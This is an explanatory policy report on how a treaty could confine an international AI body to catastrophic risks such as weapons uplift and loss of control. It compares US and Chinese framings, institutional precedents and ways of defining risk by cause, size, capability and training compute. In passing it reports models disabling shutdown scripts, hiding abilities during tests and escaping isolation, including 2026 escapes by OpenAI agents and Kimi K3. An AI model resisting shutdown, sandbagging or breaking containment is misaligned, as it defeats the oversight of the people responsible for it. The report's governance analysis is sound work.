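# Limiting an international AI body to catastrophic risks: how to draft the mandate and keep it from expanding

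## What is a catastrophic-risk-only mandate?

An international body is an organisation that states create by agreement to do a job they cannot do well separately, such as inspecting one another's nuclear plants or sharing out radio frequencies. Its mandate sets out which subjects it may deal with and what powers it may use. In spring 2023 Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, three of the founders of the AI company OpenAI, proposed a body for very capable AI, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that states do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. UN Secretary-General António Guterres soon backed the idea, and other proposals followed.

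These proposals differ widely in how much the body should take on. A catastrophic-risk-only mandate would confine it to a few AI dangers that could cause mass harm across borders. These are usually AI help with weapons of mass destruction and loss of human control over AI systems. National authorities or other organisations would remain responsible for governments' other concerns, such as disinformation, job losses and unequal access to computing power.

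### Where to find a mandate, and who applies it

The founding treaty, which lawyers call the constituent instrument, creates the body. It states the body's purposes, usually in an article or two near the front, then lists its functions and sets up its organs. Treaty language tends to be general, so much of the working mandate comes from decisions in which members tell the staff what to do in the coming year or two, and from the budget they vote. The budget can matter as much as the wording. A task without money doesn't get done, and a government that offers extra money for a favourite subject can get the body to work on it without any change to the treaty.

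Most bodies divide the work of applying the mandate among three organs. An assembly of all members approves the budget and settles the large questions. A smaller council meets more often and supervises. A secretariat of permanent staff does the daily work and drafts many of the papers on which the other two vote. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague follows this pattern, with a conference of all member states, a council of 41 members and a technical secretariat that includes the inspectors. When members disagree about whether a new task falls within the mandate, the dispute normally goes first to these same organs, so to that extent the body judges its own limits.

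Subject scope means the matters a body may deal with. The OPCW deals with chemical weapons, so a state that suspects its neighbour of growing anthrax must take the complaint elsewhere. Functional scope means what the body may do about those matters. OPCW inspectors may enter a declared chemical plant and check its records, but they cannot fine the owner. Scope expansion is growth of either kind beyond what the founders agreed, with or without an amendment. Suppose states set up an AI body to study whether chatbots help people make pathogens. Its subject scope would grow if its staff began to rate chatbots on false claims about vaccines. Its functional scope would grow if they kept to pathogens but moved from publishing test methods to naming the companies that fail the tests.

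Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) groups the possible functions of AI governance into four categories: building shared scientific knowledge, setting norms and standards, spreading the benefits of AI to poorer countries, and collective security, which includes preparing for existential risks. A catastrophic-risk-only mandate belongs mostly under collective security, with only as much scientific work and standard-setting as the risks it covers require. It leaves out the sharing of benefits, although policy discussion in poorer countries has focused more on AI's opportunities than on its dangers. Limiting the risks a body covers still leaves its functions open, since a body confined to two dangers could be anything from a panel of scientists to an inspectorate with rights of entry.

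### The two dangers on the list

Weapons uplift is help from an AI system that makes it materially easier to build or use biological, chemical, nuclear or radiological weapons. The comparison is with what the same person could do using a library and a search engine. A model adds little by reciting a textbook, but more by working out why a bacterial culture keeps dying or finding a way around an ingredient the user cannot buy. The danger arises because developers train general-purpose models on very broad collections of text, which may include the groundwork of weapons science, and often connect them to tools that look up more. *Framework seeks to keep AI in line* (Jiang, 2025) quotes a 2025 policy document in which Chinese officials described this route and warned that extremists or terrorists could use such systems to design, make and use these weapons. The American and British governments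 have institutes that test models for dangerous capabilities, including biological ones.

Loss of control is a situation in which people can no longer correct, restrain or shut down an AI system. Nobody has reported a full case, but smaller failures that point the same way are now common enough to appear in official documents. *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), the latest edition of guidance from China's cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, describes models that disabled shutdown scripts to continue a task, models that hid their abilities once they noticed a test, and models that broke out of isolation into real outside systems. Two escapes in summer 2026 also fell far short of a system that nobody can switch off. According to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), escaped agents from the American company OpenAI intruded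 on the model-sharing platform Hugging Face in July, and Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, got around a test enclosure at Britain's AI Security Institute in August.

The list is short because rival governments have to agree on it. Neither Washington nor Beijing gains if a terrorist group acquires a pathogen or an AI system escapes its developers' control, and both governments have already written at least the first of these dangers into domestic policy. Other subjects lack this shared interest, a basis in domestic policy, or both. Both governments fear AI-run hacking, for example, but each also fears the other as its source. In September 2026 China's state security minister, Chen Yixin, named models from the American companies Anthropic and OpenAI as possible serious risks to Chinese infrastructure. A body that took up hacking would have to deal with an active dispute between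 its two most important members.

### What "AI safety" covers in China

Chinese has one word, *anquan* (安全), for both safety and security, so translators into English have to choose between them. When the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University translated a draft Chinese standard on training data, it translated the word both ways in the title, which begins with "Cybersecurity Technology" and continues with "Safety Specifications". The introduction to CSET's *Safety Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-Training and Fine-Tuning Data* refers to material that shows China "in an unflattering light", which an English-speaking engineer would hardly expect to find in a safety standard.

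Chinese law matches this vocabulary. China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services took effect in August 2023 and bind companies that offer chatbots and similar services to the public. Article 4 requires providers and users to uphold core socialist values. It forbids them to generate content that incites subversion of state power or the overthrow of the socialist system, endangers national security, harms the country's image, or undermines national unity and social stability. It also covers terrorism, ethnic hatred, pornography and false and harmful information. Under Article 17, a service able to shape public opinion or mobilise the public must undergo an *anquan* (safety or security) assessment. Political reach therefore triggers the assessment, regardless of the model's skill at chemistry.

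Two terms help separate this from the short list. Content control means rules on what information AI systems or networks may produce or carry. A stability goal is the aim of protecting a government or social order from unrest, dissent or ideological challenge. The 2023 measures serve both. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) argues that control over politically sensitive content has been the main reason for China's binding AI rules, with privacy, discrimination and jobs as secondary concerns.

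Catastrophic risk entered Chinese policy by a softer route. TC260, the standards committee, works under the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, and has issued an AI Safety Governance Framework each September since 2024. The framework is guidance without legal force, though China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026), an interview with the law scholar Wen Yuheng, describes the newest version as a benchmark that regulators may follow. Version 2.0, of September 2025, covers nearly thirty risks in three classes:

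- Inherent risks lie in the technology itself, for instance invented answers or biased training data.
- Application risks come from use and misuse, for instance deepfakes.
- Derivative risks are wider effects on society and the environment. They include falling demand for labour, strain on electricity and water, and emotional dependence on chatbots.

Both entries on the short list appear in version 2.0. The document says that a sudden leap in intelligence could lead AI to acquire resources, copy itself and compete with humanity for control, and it suggests circuit breakers and "one-click control" for extreme situations. On weapons, it proposes keeping sensitive nuclear, biological, chemical and missile data out of training sets. It calls the weapons danger "loss of control over knowledge and capabilities", so "loss of control", which in English usually means a runaway machine, here also covers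 the spread of know-how. More important for a treaty drafter, version 2.0 also lists changing views on employment, childbirth and education as a challenge to the traditional social order. Jiang reports that Wang Yingchun, a researcher at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, described the purpose of version 2.0 as one task: protecting national security, social stability and the long-term survival of humanity.

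Version 3.0 came out on 14 September 2026 and is the best guide to how Beijing now frames the matter. The committee gives development and safety equal weight, calls innovation the first priority, and says that AI must always remain under human control. President Xi Jinping had used nearly the same words in Shanghai in July. TC260 also calls for work on consensus norms for catastrophic AI risks, which suggests that Chinese officials can treat those risks as a separate category when they talk to foreigners. But in the same document, TC260 lists the use of export controls by "individual countries" to cut off supplies of chips and software among AI's inherent risks. A mandate for AI *anquan*, read the Chinese way, could therefore cover American chip policy.

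Chinese institutions show the same mixture. In February 2025, alongside the Paris AI summit, a group of Chinese experts launched the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), presenting it as China's counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes. It is a network of existing organisations, centred on Tsinghua University, and it mainly represents China in talks abroad. It does not test models itself, but several of its members do. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) found that their tests range from whether a model produces output harmful to China's image to whether it would advise a user on making dangerous chemicals. *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* (Geopolitechs newsletter, 2025) predicted that a China-led world organisation, since founded as WAICO,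 would take over the network's international role.

### What the United States accepts and rejects

The Trump administration has largely dropped the word "safety". In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and told it to focus on demonstrable national security risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick complained that censorship and regulation had too long been imposed under the guise of national security. That July, the White House's AI Action Plan told federal officials to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from the government's standard guide to AI risk. It also accused international bodies of promoting burdensome rules and cultural agendas at odds with American values.

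The United States has not fully followed its stated position that government should look for concrete threats to the nation and leave speech alone. The Action Plan also told agencies to buy language models only from developers who keep them free of ideological bias, which is a condition on content, though it binds only developers who sell to the government. And when CAISI evaluated models from the Chinese company DeepSeek in September 2025, it measured how often they repeated Chinese Communist Party narratives. American evaluators thus assessed political output and security flaws together, much as Singer and colleagues observed Chinese evaluators doing.

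Washington is plainly interested in countering weapons uplift. President Trump told the UN General Assembly in September 2025 that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the ban on biological weapons with an AI verification system. The same week, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Security Council that the United States rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert centralised control over AI. Washington has shown less interest in loss of control. The Action Plan treats it mainly as a research problem. The Straits Times reported that in September 2026, after researchers at Anthropic warned of human extinction, Trump dismissed such talk and stressed the American lead over China. AI was nonetheless on the agenda for talks between the US and Chinese governments later that month.

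The two governments overlap on weapons uplift and, less firmly, on loss of control, which the Chinese texts address more explicitly than the American ones. No single term for this overlap would mean the same thing to both. "AI safety" becomes *anquan* in a Chinese text, which brings in political content. "National security", the term Washington prefers, would not keep political content out either, because Article 4 of China's 2023 measures already forbids content that endangers national security. Founders who wanted the narrow mandate would therefore have to name the specific dangers in it.

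Most of the evidence on whether even a precise list would hold comes from older institutions. The records of the IAEA, the OPCW, the 2012 telecommunications conference and several bodies whose charters forbid certain subjects help show whether written limits last once members or staff have reasons to exceed them. They also help separate the effect of a treaty's wording from the effects of votes, money and the interests of powerful members.

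## Why limit an AI body to catastrophic risks, and what would the limit cost?

The case for limiting an international AI body to catastrophic risks has three premises. Rival powers share an interest in avoiding a few AI dangers. They disagree about free speech, individual rights and how far the state should go to maintain social order. A body that takes up those disagreements will lose members or stop making decisions. If all three premises are true, founders who want both the United States and China as members should limit the body to the shared dangers.

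In *Proposal for an International AI Governance Organisation to Prevent Catastrophic AI Outcomes* (2025), Judit Bayer argues for a body, started by the European Union, whose only task would be to prevent catastrophes from advanced AI. She calls privacy, bias and market regulation important but leaves them out because she sees no prospect of global agreement on them. The body would enforce its few rules through APIs, the interfaces that outside software uses to reach a model on its developer's computers. Developers would register the APIs of high-risk models, and the body could remove any that broke the rules from the register. Bayer concedes that copied or unregistered APIs would escape this control. So would a model that anyone can download, since it needs no API.

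### Do rival powers share the dangers?

*The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* (2026), an article from the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, collects much of the evidence that governments agree about these risks. China and the United Arab Emirates have published frameworks for the risks of the most advanced models, and South Korea and Brazil have passed laws. In May 2026 the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said that Washington and Beijing would set up a protocol to keep such models away from terrorists. Most of this is domestic policy, so it shows that governments have similar worries, but not that they would accept obligations to one another.

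The planned protocol goes further, and so do two later agreements between Presidents Trump and Xi. In September, they agreed on a channel for talks about AI safety, as CBS News reported in *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. In November, they agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

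Scientists have agreed on much more than their governments have. In October 2023 Yoshua Bengio, Andrew Yao, Stuart Russell and Zhang Yaqin started the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), which have since brought senior Chinese and Western researchers together five times. In Beijing in March 2024, the researchers proposed in their *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* that no AI system should copy or improve itself without human approval, gain undue power, or substantially help anyone design weapons of mass destruction. They then showed the proposal to senior Chinese officials, who were enthusiastic, according to the research organisation FAR.AI's *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*.

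Six months later in Venice, IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) asked states to cooperate on safety, separately from the contest over AI capabilities. It also called for an international body to bring national AI safety authorities together. The body would start with minimum preparedness measures: model registers, disclosure by developers, and tripwires (agreed warning signs that trigger a response). Later it could check compliance, and states could close their markets to those who did not comply. The London statement of April 2026 asked states, "the US and China in particular", to recognise a common threat from cyberattacks and biological misuse by non-state actors. Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) gives its full text.

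These signatures don't bind any government, but some of China's worried scientists have access to its leaders. Zheng Nanning, who briefed the Politburo on AI in April 2025, warned at the World AI Conference in Shanghai that July about losing control over AI that improves itself, according to *Special Edition*, a newsletter on the conference.

On 16 November 2026, Qing (2026) wrote in *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints. The article, *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* (roughly, "How to meet the practical challenges of global AI governance"), adds that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and might even threaten human survival. According to jacquesthibs (2026), in *Trump on superintelligence*, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on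 existential risk in so authoritative a Chinese outlet, though some readers may take it as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy. Experts remain divided on whether Chinese policymakers take catastrophic risk seriously. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026), in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, summarised a July discussion in which some participants thought policymakers would do so only once they saw evidence of human-level AI, while others thought the shift had begun.

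States that share a fear of catastrophe may also be unwilling to make the sacrifices needed to prevent it. Thomas Greminger, director of the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, argues in its *America and China can be allies against AI catastrophe* (2026) that a shared instinct for self-preservation may be enough to bring the two countries together, as it was for the ozone layer and nuclear proliferation. That seems right for stopping terrorists from using AI to develop weapons, because keeping a model from them would do little to set back either country in its race with the other. Loss of control is harder, because the obvious precaution is to hold back a system until its developers understand it, and a government that does so alone may fall behind. Greminger quotes Trump saying that whoever wins the AI race "is probably going to win, period".

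### Does the disagreement reach into the list?

Chinese and American positions on values are as far apart as the argument supposes. Qing writes that Western countries start from individual rights, while developing countries weigh those rights against the public interest and stress fair development. As a result, Qing says, the two groups draw different ethical red lines on autonomous weapons, deepfakes and the use of data.

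The Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank, is more hopeful. In *The Forum on AI Risk and Resilience (FAIRR)*, it claims that countries generally agree on preventing discrimination, and cites the wide acceptance of the UN convention against racial discrimination. But countries that accept a general convention can still disagree about how to test a hiring model for bias, and the White House no longer wants the US government's own guide to AI risk to mention diversity.

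A bigger difficulty for the narrow mandate is that some lists of supposedly shared dangers already include disputed ones. GCSP's article presents four risks as undisputed: cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, unpredictable autonomous systems, and large-scale persuasion and manipulation. Any rule against the last of these would regulate content. A Chinese official could apply it to foreign reporting on Xinjiang, and an American official would call the result censorship.

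Even Bayer, who warns against putting content regulation into the founding charter, counts strategic disinformation among the threats. Her register of interfaces would also extend the approach of company terms of use, which she says ban disinformation, military use and surveillance. The body could therefore end up controlling content through enforcement, even if the drafters kept content regulation out of the charter.

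Safety advocates also widen the list. At a 2025 meeting in Athens, experts raised seven areas for red lines, including the manipulation of children, autonomous weapons, and human rights and justice, according to The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* (2026). They did not reach full consensus on specific lines. By contrast, the Paris Declaration of 9 November 2026, which nine governments and nine companies signed, stays close to the short list. Its text, in Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), focuses particularly on cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control.

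| Source | Weapons uplift | Loss of control | Cyberattack | Mass persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDAIS, Beijing | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Tsinghua AIR (IDAIS, London) | Yes, biological | Yes, as a later risk | Yes, as the most urgent | No |
| GCSP, July 2026 | Yes, biological and chemical | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The Future Society | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Government.nl (Paris Declaration) | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
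| Qing | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Loss of control appears on all six lists. Weapons uplift, which looks like the easiest case, is missing from the *Qiushi* essay, where Qing instead discusses forged recordings of politicians and falsified historical footage. Cyberattack is on every list even though the two governments accuse each other of it. The scientists in London avoided this problem by covering only attackers who act without a government's authority. That limit would be harder to apply in practice because states sometimes use criminals and contractors to do their hacking, as SCSP points out, and a body would have to decide whom the attackers were working for.

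Loss of control also raises disputes over blame. About a week after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Zhong (2026), in *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* (roughly, "Who takes the blame if AI gets out of control?"), argued on *Qiushi*'s website that more and more people regard the danger as real, and presented the incident as proof that America's market-led approach pays too little attention to safety. Beijing and Washington could agree to study such incidents and still clash as soon as an international body named the laboratory at fault. Narrowing the body's list of subjects would not remove this dispute, because it is about functional scope.

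### Would a wider body fail?

Supporters of a narrow mandate often have in mind the 2012 telecommunications conference, where states split over internet content. The record of AI diplomacy is more mixed. All 193 UN member states took part in the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva in July 2026, where the agenda ran from economic opportunity to human rights. The broad agenda didn't drive members away, but it may have made decisions harder, since some of the experts whom Tanner and colleagues heard called the discussion abstract and questioned where it would lead. The scientific panel that reported to the meeting also declined to recommend policies because it feared politicising its evidence.

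The Paris Declaration's short list was also not enough to bring in the United States or China, neither of which signed. The founding agreement of WAICO, the Chinese-led organisation with development aims, drew 29 signatures, none from a Western state. The two texts differ in much besides breadth, including who called the meeting, so the comparison proves little by itself, but it suggests that governments consider more than subject scope. The Paris text also commits developers to strict safety standards under national oversight, with independent evaluation, and the United States may dislike those requirements whatever subjects they cover.

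In *Global AI Governance and the United Nations*, Ryan Nabil, an American technology policy analyst, gives another reason for doubt. The General Assembly's first resolution on autonomous weapons, in 2023, was non-binding and dealt with one kind of weapon, yet five countries, including India and Russia, voted against it, and eight, including China, abstained. Nabil concludes that the UN would do better to begin with less polarised, non-military uses of AI.

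Qing reaches a similar conclusion from the Chinese side and recommends starting with climate warnings, disease monitoring and disaster relief, so that governments build trust on less sensitive subjects. This reverses the order Bayer wants. Chinese opinion varies, however, and Jia and Wang (2026), in *Governing AI before it governs us*, called technical safety standards the lowest common denominator among states and the practical place to begin, which is much closer to the narrow mandate. Building trust through easy subjects also takes time. The London signatories expected terrorists and criminals with minimal means to gain some state-level hacking abilities within a year, and a joint flood-warning project might not have built much trust by then.

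### What the limit would cost

The most obvious drawback of limiting the body to catastrophic risks is that it would do nothing for people whom AI already harms, such as a woman denied a loan by a biased model or a dissident whom the police find by face recognition. Defenders reply that national regulators and other organisations can take up these harms, and that a body with a wider mandate would include the governments that run the surveillance. This reply is convincing on surveillance, because those governments would block any serious rule, but less so on discrimination, where a wider body might achieve something modest. A new institution would also draw on a limited supply of diplomats and specialists, so work on the problems it leaves out may suffer. Bayer would let the organisation add branches on ethics, human rights and data governance over time, but a government that joined because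 those subjects were excluded would then have reason to feel cheated.

Poorer states have a different complaint. In the more than 1,500 written submissions the UN gathered before the Geneva dialogue, governments were the only group that ranked capacity-building (help with skills, equipment and institutions) first. Most other groups put safety first. According to World Bank figures cited by Qing, a few developed countries hold 87 per cent of large models and 91 per cent of the industry's venture capital. A country with almost none of either might well doubt that a body concerned with frontier models would do much for it.

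Part of the answer is that a pathogen would reach her country too, and that the limit allows some kinds of help. The scientists in London urged governments to invest in detecting and containing AI-enabled biological attacks, especially in regions whose weak biosecurity makes everyone more vulnerable. A laboratory built for that purpose would also help in an ordinary outbreak. The body could pay for it without becoming a development agency, although members would soon argue about how much else counts as preparedness.

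A body limited to catastrophic risks could also begin without most poorer states. According to the UN's scientific panel, the United States accounts for roughly 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China for roughly 15 per cent. An agreement between these two governments could therefore cover most of the places where developers train the largest models.

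Critics fear that limiting the body to catastrophic risks would entrench the leading AI companies. Tsinghua CISS, a university security studies centre, argues that American talk of "existential risks" from "frontier models" presents American companies as both the source of the danger and essential partners in controlling it. Qing attacks "small circles" that bypass the UN and shut out the global South. The London statement recommends delaying the release of some open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, because no one can recall them afterwards. Yet participants in a discussion summarised by Tanner and colleagues thought that China had helped other countries build capacity more by releasing open-weight models than by making diplomatic commitments. Rules to stop AI from helping people build weapons could therefore slow a main route by which poorer countries get capable AI, and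 leave the leading companies with more customers.

Bayer proposes rotating seats, rights of appeal and public comment, and would not let companies define the risk categories on their own. These measures would give outsiders more say, but a delayed release would still have the same effect on a university that cannot afford an American subscription. Tying delays closely to dangerous abilities shown in tests would protect it better, because ordinary open models would stay available.

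Some critics doubt that anyone can separate catastrophic risk from ordinary regulation. SCSP wants a single forum for criminal misuse, social harms and interference between states because the lines between them blur. In the London recommendations, for example, the signatories want companies to verify users' identities and monitor their activity to stop biological misuse, with safeguards for privacy. A body limited to pathogens would still need a view on how closely a company may watch its customers, and privacy is one of the subjects Bayer excludes.

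The body could require companies to catch dangerous requests and leave the method to national law. Inspectors would then find it harder to compare countries' systems, and a government might use the requirement to justify surveillance it already wanted. Even a narrow list of risks therefore cannot keep out every contested subject, but that does not mean the body needs general authority over privacy. A chemical inspector can check a factory's safety records without having authority over labour law.

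### Is even a narrow body too much?

Others think even the narrow proposal goes too far. President Trump rejected global AI regulation at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Nabil objects mainly to a general agency without a specific mandate, but part of his argument also applies to a narrow one. He says that governments can define the spread of nuclear weapons fairly concretely, whereas experts still dispute the long-term dangers of AI, so a body would struggle to agree on what to prevent. The escapes of 2026, which happened after he wrote, give governments actual incidents to discuss but do not establish how likely a catastrophe is. Zhong acknowledges that some researchers, including Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, think people who fear an AI takeover are projecting human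 behaviour onto machines.

SCSP rules out a treaty organisation because the US Senate is slow to ratify treaties and many Americans distrust international institutions. It instead proposes a forum under the G20 group of large economies that would write non-binding standards and have regulators review one another's work. The forum would also discuss what counts as legitimate AI-assisted speech, possibly around elections, so it would cover many more subjects than a body limited to catastrophic risks.

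Countries can cooperate on the dangers of AI without creating a global authority. The day after his speech in Shenzhen, Trump told reporters that he and Xi had agreed on "joint guardrails", which suggests that he objects more to global authority than to such cooperation. Greminger supports a compact with shared definitions of extreme risk, minimum safeguards and joint responses, but no heavy regulation. Washington might accept such a compact, though it would not accept an inspectorate. Without inspectors, members would have to take much of one another's compliance on trust.

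## How could a treaty define the risks it covers?

Governments have to define which dangers an agreement covers, whether or not it creates an inspectorate. They could define them by the cause or size of the harm, by what an AI system can do, by the computing power used to train it, or by whether the effects cross a border. Existing laws and proposals mostly combine two or three of these tests.

California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, requires developers of the largest models to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. Under the statute, which appears in full in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a "catastrophic risk" is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than one billion dollars in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also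 do one of the following:

- provide "expert-level assistance" in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision";
- evade the control of its developer or user.

A frontier model is a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. The law therefore treats a case as catastrophic only if it passes tests for cause, size of harm and computing power.

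### Naming the causes

SB 53 covers only risks that arise from the causes it lists. If a model flooded an election with forgeries, that would not count as a catastrophic risk, however much damage it did. The law also excludes dangerous information that anyone could find elsewhere in much the same form.

The European Union has a longer and looser list. Developers of the most advanced general-purpose models can voluntarily follow its code of practice to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of that code specifies four systemic risks that every signatory must assess: weapons, loss of control, large-scale cyberattack and harmful manipulation. The code defines harmful manipulation as the "strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs" by targeting large populations or important decision-makers.

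The official *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) also requires signatories to look for further risks themselves, and to consider examples ranging from privacy and the environment to "illegal, violent, hateful, radicalising, or false content". It quotes the AI Act's definition, under which a systemic risk can be a negative effect on public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights "or the society as a whole". EU members share courts that can limit how broadly such words are interpreted. In a treaty with China, "society as a whole" would cover almost any goal related to stability.

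Manipulation appears on a Chinese list too. The Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory tests models against a framework of "red lines" (unacceptable outcomes) and "yellow lines" (early warning signs). Its 2025 tests covered seven areas: cyber offence, biological and chemical risks, persuasion and manipulation, strategic deception, uncontrolled AI research, self-replication, and collusion between AI systems. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports a newer round of tests that still includes persuasion and manipulation. Negotiators who merged the existing lists of frontier risks would therefore bring a question about content into the treaty, with both European and Chinese precedents for including it.

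A closed list misses any risk its drafters failed to foresee. In *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, Chin (2025) examines six dangers, including gradual loss of control, environmental risk and geopolitical risk, and remarks that the choice of categories in this literature seems fairly subjective. Gradual loss of control is particularly difficult to cover in a treaty. If people hand over decisions to AI systems bit by bit, there may be no identifiable incident, although the result could be as bad as a sudden escape.

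A list of causes also covers trivial cases. A chatbot that helps a teenager make a little chlorine gas has arguably helped make a chemical weapon, but no government needs an international body to deal with that. The second test is meant to exclude such cases.

### Setting a size

The number in a size test is set by bargaining. California State Assembly analyses of SB 53 give a threshold of 100 deaths or serious injuries in an earlier draft and 50 after later amendments. The earlier draft also covered harm from a "single incident, scheme, or course of conduct", according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*. The final law keeps only "single incident". Although the lower number widened the definition, removing the other words narrowed it, because a campaign of ten attacks that each killed 40 people would no longer qualify.

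Chin sets the threshold at "several million fatalities", tens of thousands of times higher than California's. An international body would probably want a threshold between the two. A train crash can kill 50 people and a software failure can cost a billion dollars, so if harm on either scale were enough to fall under the treaty, the body would spend its time on ordinary accidents.

A high death threshold restrains the body less than one might expect, because the body has to act before anyone dies. The definitions therefore refer to risk rather than harm, and someone has to estimate how many people a model might kill. There is no agreed method for doing this, so one honest expert could estimate zero deaths and another a million for the same model.

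Defining risks by the size of the harm, without specifying its cause, also does little to prevent content control. Riots kill people, and a government can blame a riot on something its citizens read. Chin's definition is even more open to this use because it counts "severe disruption to the social and political global order" as an alternative to mass death. A ruling party facing protests in several countries at once could plausibly cite those words.

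### Measuring what a system can do

A treaty could cover every AI system above some level of ability instead of predicting harm. The AI Act does roughly this by tying systemic risk to "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. But this standard rises as those models improve. A model that can guide someone through making a pathogen might no longer meet the definition once newer models overtake it, though it would be just as dangerous as before. The definition could also cover a new model that is excellent at algebra but very poor at biology.

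A treaty could define the risks it covers by a fixed standard, but someone has to be able to measure it. In November 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a California group that wants to halt the race to superhuman AI, published a full draft treaty by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. It defines superintelligence as an AI so capable that it "could plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". No inspector could test for that, so under the draft the parties must assume that anyone who develops AI without authorisation and above the treaty's limits is aiming for superintelligence. The Chemical Weapons Convention also depends partly on purpose, but here the parties must infer the purpose from unauthorised work above a numerical limit.

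Better measurements exist for general ability. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) puts models and tests on a single numerical scale, so models that never took the same test can be compared. A treaty could set its limit as a score on that scale. However, a general score doesn't measure skill with pathogens. A small model trained only on virus data might score badly and still be more dangerous than any chatbot.

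Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested in November 2026 that laboratories adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. They would not cross a limit until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied for Anthropic that loss is an excellent research tool but has drawbacks as a limit. Pretraining loss does not depend on the second stage of training, in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems. A treaty that relied on loss alone could therefore miss much of what makes a model useful to an attacker.

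The weakness of all these measures is that nobody can take them until at least part of the training is over. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit training by capability, but they write that nobody can confidently predict what a new AI will be able to do, so they use computing power as a substitute.

### Counting computing power

A developer can estimate the number of operations a training run will need before it starts, and an outsider can check the estimate against the chips used. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) argued that this count was the most suitable measure then available for identifying models that deserve closer scrutiny, because it correlates with capability and risk.

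Scher and colleagues base their draft treaty on limits on training compute. States would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, slightly below what DeepSeek used for its V3 model, and monitor those above 10²². The lower threshold equals about a week of training on 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost around $500,000 in 2025, so a hobbyist would not cross it by accident. As a precedent, they cite the 1974 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union capped underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons. A numerical limit leaves negotiators much less room to argue about its meaning than a word like "large" does.

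The existing compute thresholds are out of date: the EU's may now cover too many models, and California's covers too few. The AI Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations carries systemic risk. The experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter expected it to apply to between 5 and 15 companies, but warned that hundreds of models might pass the threshold within a few years. California's SB 53 sets its threshold ten times higher. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, disclosed in December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, each took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. Those models would not count as frontier models under SB 53.

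backslashN (2026), in the LessWrong forum post *backslashN's Shortform*, called the disclosure really bad news for agreements that rely on checking computing power. Another commenter, Vladimir Nesov, pointed out that the word "most" means Anthropic's strongest models could have used more. The limit in Scher and colleagues' draft is also a hundred times lower than California's, so it would still have applied to a model trained with 10²⁵ operations.

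But any fixed limit on computing power becomes less effective as training methods improve, because reaching a given ability takes fewer operations. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the computing power needed falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that once took 10²⁶ operations to train would fall below a limit of 10²⁴ in a little over four years. At the more recent estimate by Ho and colleagues, about a factor of six each year, it would take just over two and a half years.

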